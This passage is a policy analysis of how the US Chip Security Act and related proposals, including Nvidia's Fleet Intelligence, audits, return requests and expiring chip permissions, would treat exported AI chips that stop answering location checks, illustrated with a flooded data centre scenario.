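The amendment lets Commerce decide how long the "reasonable time" is, and that choice would largely determine how many reports BIS received. The illustrative fleet from the earlier calculations, scaled up to a million exported chips, has 16,000 silent diverted chips and 19,600 silent lawful ones on the day of a missed check. About 8,500 of the lawful chips are still silent after a week, and 4,900 after 30 days. A 30-day period would therefore eliminate three-quarters of the reports about lawful chips and keep all the reports about diverted ones.

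Extending the deadline beyond 30 days would spare almost no additional lawful chips from being reported, but a firmware fault can last for months, as Meta found with its network cards. If a similar fault stopped a whole generation of chips from answering location checks, their owners could do nothing until the manufacturer fixed it, and a fixed 30-day deadline would produce a large number of reports about working chips. Commerce could avoid this by pausing the deadline for faults the manufacturer has confirmed.

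The amendment allows time to repair the *mechanism*, but this doesn't help when the chip itself is broken. If a board has burned out, there is nothing to repair, and the owner instead needs to show what happened to it.

### Proof other than a reply

An owner might be able to do that with an inventory or an audit. The June amendment defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include these:

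- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic attestations, by a company with its headquarters in the United States, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks by a landmark server;
- any other method that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that a chip has not been diverted to a destination of concern.

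To make an attestation, a US-headquartered company must certify that it or its subsidiaries keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The amendment does not address retired chips anywhere else, although retirement is probably the most common reason that chips permanently stop reporting. If a company scraps 500 chips, it can record this when it attests to its inventory, whereas a company that relies on location checks would need some way to account for each chip that stopped reporting.

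Commerce could also vary the mechanisms it requires by region and company, because the risk of diversion varies a lot between buyers. For example, it could accept attestations from a large American cloud company but require both location checks and audits from a new reseller.

The proposed rules are less clear about what happens when two mechanisms give conflicting results. If a chip misses its location checks but an auditor finds it in a cupboard and reads its serial number, the audit might count as confirmation, and nobody would need to report the chip. But serial numbers can mislead, as the Super Micro case suggests, so a careful rule would accept an audit of a chip that has stopped reporting only if the auditor had powered it up or had the board examined.

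Rehman objects that the audits are "periodic", because a company that knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did. Rehman would make the inspections random or give very short notice, as nuclear inspectors do. The June amendment does not require this or stop Commerce from requiring it.

### Kill switches

The May 2025 bill would have had Commerce study ways to modify how illicitly acquired chips work. Huizenga's August draft dropped that study and added a clause about kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area.

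Under the June version of the clause, nothing in the section directs Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or geofencing, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The clause does not prohibit either. A future Commerce Department that wanted to disable chips that do not report would have to find the authority elsewhere, and chip companies would probably challenge it in court.

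### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By July, the chip bill was due to be included in a package of amendments to the Senate's version of the defence bill, according to Sen. Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news item on his website.

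On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and that congressional leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill. According to Faisal, the final text would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring. That text had not yet appeared, so it was not known whether the negotiators had kept the June clause on reporting.

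If the June timetable survived and the president signed the bill in late December 2026, Commerce would owe Congress an assessment by July 2027, a proposed rule by September and a final rule by December. The rule would probably not reach most of the chips already abroad, because the amendment applies to chips being exported, re-exported or transferred within a country.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

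On 30 November 2026, before Congress had acted, Nvidia said in *NVIDIA Announces Expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance Programs* that it would require non-US "neocloud" providers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Neoclouds mainly rent out AI chips, as Megaspeed does.

Nvidia did not explain what happens when a chip fails to report, and its description of the requirement includes no reporting schedule, grace period or penalty. The customer appears to use the tool to answer an audit, so there may be no regular check-in to miss. Nvidia could presumably stop selling to a customer whose chips disappeared, as it did when it put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, but it has not said how many missing chips would lead to that.

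The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far. The new requirement should raise that number, but it does not mention other foreign buyers, such as universities or manufacturers that run their own servers. A front company might avoid the requirement by claiming to want the chips for its own use. Nvidia says, however, that it will also continue to visit customers' sites after shipment.

Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia's announcements will affect its business partners in Malaysia and Singapore, and that the tool is free. A small provider would therefore pay mainly for staff time and any network changes it needs.

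### Return requests, registers and expiring permissions

Avellar and Grunewald propose that holders ship named chips to a US embassy at short notice, a check that works even if a chip cannot reply. BIS could choose chips at random, including chips that report normally, and investigate any holder who failed to deliver. Suppose a company has secretly sold 50 of its 1,000 chips. If BIS asks for 20 at random, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them has been sold. If the company has sold 37 per cent of its chips, asking for five gives a 90 per cent chance of including a sold one. The main advantage of this method is that the odds stay the same even if the smuggler has learned to fake location replies.

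The requests also burden honest owners, who usually have to shut down a server to remove a chip and may be without the chip for weeks. BIS could reduce this burden by mostly requesting chips that have already stopped reporting, since nobody is using a dead board. It would still need to request some chips at random to catch smugglers whose chips appear to reply.

A request also has to reach the right person. The single tracking body that CSET recommends would help with that. The June amendment would let Commerce do part of this work by keeping a record of each chip's location and current user, and by demanding the necessary information from anyone involved in the chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, distribution or export. The August draft would have let Commerce demand information only from licence holders, and it left open, in a bracketed note, what record anyone was supposed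 to maintain.

A register could also accept advance notice of planned shutdowns. If a data centre told BIS on 1 March that it would move 300 chips to a new hall between 10 and 20 March, BIS would expect those chips to be silent on 12 March. EU fishing masters already have to notify the monitoring centre before they switch off a tracking device in port. A smuggler could file the same notice to gain ten days, so it should include a return date and a location. BIS should treat chips that are still silent after the return date as more suspicious than other silent chips. Owners could not give notice of power cuts or burst pipes.

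Under a more drastic design, a version of IAPS's region locking, each chip's permission to run would expire unless a successful location check renewed it. Nobody would have to decide whether a chip that stopped reporting had been diverted, and a chip smuggled to Shanghai would lose most of its value unless the buyer found a way around the lock.

For the same reason, a fault in the verifier would do much more damage. If the servers that issued permissions failed for longer than the permissions lasted, lawful chips around the world would stop. A longer permission would make that less likely but give a smuggler's customer more time to use the chip. With a 90-day permission, a buyer in China would get up to three months of computing from each chip, and perhaps much more if engineers there used the time to break the lock.

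### Objections and replies

The news item on Banks's website described significant tech industry opposition to the bill. Rehman assumes that the later versions set longer deadlines than the May 2025 bill because of pressure from chip companies, mainly through their trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association.

False alarms are the most serious problem for any rule about chips that stop reporting. In the fleet of a million chips, even a 30-day wait leaves 4,900 lawful chips on BIS's list, and the real number could be several times higher if owners retired many chips without recording it. A rule that fined the owner of every listed chip would be indefensible. The June amendment would only list the chips, and an owner could use the waiting period to repair a fault or, if Commerce allowed it, offer an audit instead.

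There would also be fewer investigations than reports. If the million chips were in data centres of 2,000 each, they would occupy 500 buildings, and one visit could resolve the reports about every silent chip in a building. BIS might still struggle to visit 500 sites a year, but it would not need to, because it could start with buyers it already suspected and with large groups of chips that had stayed silent.

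The industry's position on feasibility has weakened. According to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 article in *MIT Technology Review*, Nvidia privately told Representative Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that the tracking requirements were technically doable. Fleet Intelligence is also good evidence that chips can report their location. However, Nvidia has not published how often they fail to do so, and that rate would determine how useful a missing report was as a warning.

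Cost is harder to judge because nobody has estimated it for a particular rule. The June amendment requires Commerce to analyse the costs before it proposes one. It also lets Commerce waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if they unduly burden US competitiveness and certain other conditions are met. Much of the cost would come from record-keeping, which would add little expense for an owner who already tracks every board.

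Local law may prevent some lawful chips from reporting. Data-localisation rules restrict what information can leave a country, and they might cover a location reply. The June amendment directs Commerce to explain how its rules would work in countries with such restrictions and to allow flexible approaches. Audits would be the obvious substitute for reporting. Without a substitute, every chip in such a country could fail to report for a reason unrelated to its owner.

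Supporters argue that smuggling is serious enough to justify some inconvenience. FDD Action, an advocacy group linked to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called the bill critical national security legislation in its *Action Alert* (2026). Huizenga said the bill would scale up the best existing security practices. Faisal reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that people were smuggling computers with the company's chips into China.

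The 2025 versions also stated that better security could allow larger shipments and looser controls for trusted partners, and the June amendment calls for Commerce to recommend such changes. An honest buyer in Malaysia might accept location checks in exchange for a faster licence. So far, though, these changes would only be recommended, while the security requirement would be binding.

### A data centre offline for ten days

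Suppose a flood cuts off a data centre in Johor from the internet on 3 March. Its 2,000 chips still have power and continue a training run, but they cannot respond to location checks. When the connection returns on 13 March, all of them start responding again except one rack of 64 chips, which never does.

The table compares what each rule would do. It assumes that Commerce adopts the optional reporting duty with a 30-day repair period, and that expiring permissions last seven days. The presumption in the table is the stronger default described at the start, with a 30-day grace period.

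| Rule | The ten-day outage | The rack that never answers |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 draft | No report without credible information of diversion or tampering | The same, however long the silence lasts |
| June 2026 amendment | No report, because replies resume in time | Report after 30 days; BIS can demand information and inspect |
| Fleet Intelligence | No announced deadline or consequence | No announced deadline or consequence |
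| Return request | Holder must deliver any chip BIS names within 24 to 48 hours | Holder delivers the boards or faces an investigation |
| Presumption of diversion | No consequence | Owner must account for the rack within 30 days or face a penalty |
| Expiring permission | Chips stop after seven days and restart after a successful check | Diverted chips stop; the owner has nothing to prove |

Under the June amendment, the owner would not have to prove anything about the outage, because the first successful checks on 13 March would show that the chips were not in a destination of concern. If the repair period were seven days instead of 30, somebody would have to report all 2,000 chips on 10 March, and BIS would close the cases three days later. If the data centre relied on yearly audits instead of location checks, the outage would not matter.

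If a return request arrived during the flood, closed roads or a lack of couriers could make the holder miss a 48-hour deadline even though every chip was still in its rack. BIS would then investigate an innocent company, but the investigation should be short because the network operator and the neighbours could confirm the flood. A video call in which staff showed the chip and its serial number would be enough until they could ship it.

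Expiring permissions would do the most harm. The chips would stop on 10 March, in the middle of a training run, and stay idle for three days. A broken cable would waste 144,000 chip-hours, and the owner could do nothing about it unless the scheme allowed permissions to be renewed offline. A 30-day permission would avoid the loss.

### A rack that never answers again

On 13 March, 1,936 chips resume reporting and 64 do not. The outage no longer explains why those 64 are not reporting. Water may have destroyed their rack, or the owner may have used the outage to hide its sale.

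Under the August 2025 draft, the licence holder might be a server maker in Taiwan that has not been in contact with the data centre for a year. It would have no credible information about the rack and no duty to seek any, so BIS might never learn that the 64 chips are missing, even if they are in Shenzhen.

Under the June amendment, the 30 days would end on 2 April if Commerce counted from the first missed check. Whoever the final rule made responsible would then have to tell BIS that the checks had not cleared 64 chips, but would not have to prove where the chips were. BIS could next ask the data centre for information and send an inspector, which is worthwhile even if the probability of diversion is fairly low. The amendment sets no deadline for the data centre's answer, so Commerce would need to add one, perhaps another 30 days.

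If the water did destroy the rack, the owner could show the inspector the boards or the recycler's certificate listing 64 matching serial numbers. An insurance claim filed in March would help, since a smuggler would have had to deceive the insurer as well. An owner with no evidence would be in a weak position, but BIS would still have to prove diversion.

Other consequences would require less proof. A breach of the new section or its rules would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, so BIS could fine a company that concealed that a chip had stopped reporting or refused a lawful demand for information. If a company could not show an inspector what had happened to its chips, BIS could put it on the Unverified List. BIS could also refuse the next licence.

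The presumption would shift the burden of proof from BIS to the owner. The owner would have until 2 April to restore contact or account for the rack. If it did neither, BIS could impose a penalty without finding any of the chips in China. A company that threw away its boards after a flood would face the same penalty as a smuggler. To avoid that, the rule could accept less conclusive evidence when an independent record, such as the network operator's fault report, confirmed that something had gone wrong at the site on the day the rack stopped reporting.

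A return request would give the owner only a day or two, but the owner could satisfy it by delivering a dead board. BIS would not need to request all 64. If it named five and the owner delivered five water-damaged boards that the manufacturer confirmed as genuine, the owner would be unlikely to have sold most of the rack. If the owner failed to deliver any, an investigation would start, and the owner could still produce a recycler's certificate then.

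With expiring permissions, a rack in Shenzhen would stop working by 10 March unless someone had disabled the lock. The flooded rack would still not work. BIS would not know whether a rack had been diverted or flooded, and unless another rule required the owner to explain, nobody would have to find out who had sold the chips.
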